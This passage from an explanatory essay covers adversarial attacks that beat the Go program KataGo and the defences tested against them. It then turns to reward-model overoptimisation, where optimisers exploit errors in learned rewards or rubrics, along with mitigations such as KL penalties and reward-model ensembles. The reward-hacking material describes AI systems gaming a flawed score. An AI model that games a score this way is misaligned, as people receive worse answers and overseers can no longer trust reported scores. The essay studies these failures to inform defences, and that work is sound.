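KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by playing against itself. It combines a network that judges positions with a search through possible moves. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He said afterwards that even with the handicap he couldn't be confident of winning consistently.

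A program that loses to amateurs can beat the Go program KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary that lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, and the attack can work even at 10 million. One of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was one KataGo's developer had already adopted, which was to start some of the program's practice games from hand-made examples of the ring attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining KataGo against it. For the third, they built a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network. They then trained attackers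 that could query each defended program's network but couldn't compute gradients through it.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
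| Nine rounds, against the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The attack in the first row took 6% as much computation as training the program it beat, and the new attacker in the fourth and fifth rows took less than 5%. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People deal with these variations easily, but each defended program had learned to handle only the versions it had encountered, not the general idea.

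In *Beyond the Board*, a forum discussion of these results, KataGo's developer gives a likely reason. Rings seldom come up when the program plays itself, and they come in a huge number of forms, depending on their size, what is inside them and which groups are racing to capture each other. What KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to rings, so it has too little practice to handle every form, while an attacker needs to find only one that works.

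The Go results therefore count against the idea that very high skill in ordinary play brings robustness. They count less against Christiano's prediction, which was conditional on enough capacity and data. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. The bottleneck was producing the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence over the nine rounds.

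More search by the defender also helped, cutting the new attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%. This is apparently because KataGo looks ahead using the real rules of Go, so a deeper search can expose a position that its network has evaluated wrongly. A search for answers that a reward model scores highly lacks this safeguard, because it is guided only by the reward model's score.

### Reward models under pressure

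Researchers call the resulting problem overoptimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that as optimisation gets stronger, the learned reward can keep rising while the answers' real value to people levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in 2023, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for that real value. It happened both when they trained a model on the learned reward and when they used best-of-N selection, in which a system produces N answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

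The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that the gap between predicted and real reward grows predictably with the strength of the optimisation, and that real reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of selection methods. *Whether or Where?* (2026) likewise cites 2025 work on cases where real quality has a single peak. But this pattern can't be universal, because more search kept helping in the bridge example with normally distributed errors.

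*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained to satisfy a rubric, or checklist of criteria, instead of an ordinary reward model. On medical questions unlike those in training, the rubric score and a separate measure of quality rose together at first. Quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, quality fell 22 points from its peak.

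Training these models for a higher score was enough to find mistakes in the rubric, even though nobody was looking for them as an adversarial attacker would. The models still gave some good answers and had improved for a while before declining, so the damage was much milder than in the bridge example.

### Where the comparison with images fails

A system can use a learned concept without searching for the input that scores highest on it. A program that sorts holiday photographs never looks for the picture it would most confidently call a cat. An image generator asked for a face normally produces a typical face, not the one a scorer would rate highest. A commenter under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* noted that nobody would expect strange failures from this kind of sampling. The exception is a request for results so good that the training data contained nothing like them, because meeting it requires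 search again.

Developers can also limit the optimiser. A common method is to penalise a model for moving away from an earlier reference model, by choosing the distribution of answers π that maximises

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the predicted reward of answer y, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference model's distribution, π_ref. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

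π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ).

Suppose one in a million of the reference model's answers is a bad one that wrongly scores 10, and all the others score 0. With β at 2, only 0.015% of the optimised model's answers are bad. This rises to about 2% with β at 1 and 99.8% with β at 0.5. A penalty can therefore make rare errors almost harmless, but to choose it, developers need to know how large the errors are as well as how rare. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes choosing the settings using a few cases where the true reward is known. That could catch common errors, but a few cases are unlikely to include the rare ones.

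Staying close to the reference model also can't help when the scorer overrates that model's ordinary answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculated this exactly for a toy model with five possible outputs. When the scorer overrated rare, bad outputs, a flexible optimiser raised the true reward to 0.666 before stronger optimisation lowered it to 0.398, while a more restricted optimiser finished at 0.603. When the scorer instead overrated an output that was already common, the restricted optimiser could end with a true reward of only 0.042 and a predicted reward of 0.870.

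Another approach is to combine several reward models, so that an answer has to exploit errors in more than one of them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it, which would be expected if models trained on similar data share some mistakes. Similarly, adversarial images made for one classifier can also be misclassified by others.

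The image experiments are too reassuring in one respect, because they usually limit the attacker to tiny changes. A system that searches for answers or plans can move as far from familiar cases as its developers allow. Restricting it more tightly may rule out the best solution to a hard problem, since that solution may be unusual. As another commenter under Davis's essay observed, an AI's brilliant unconventional idea can also be an exploitation of a flawed score, and developers face commercial pressure to build systems that find such ideas.
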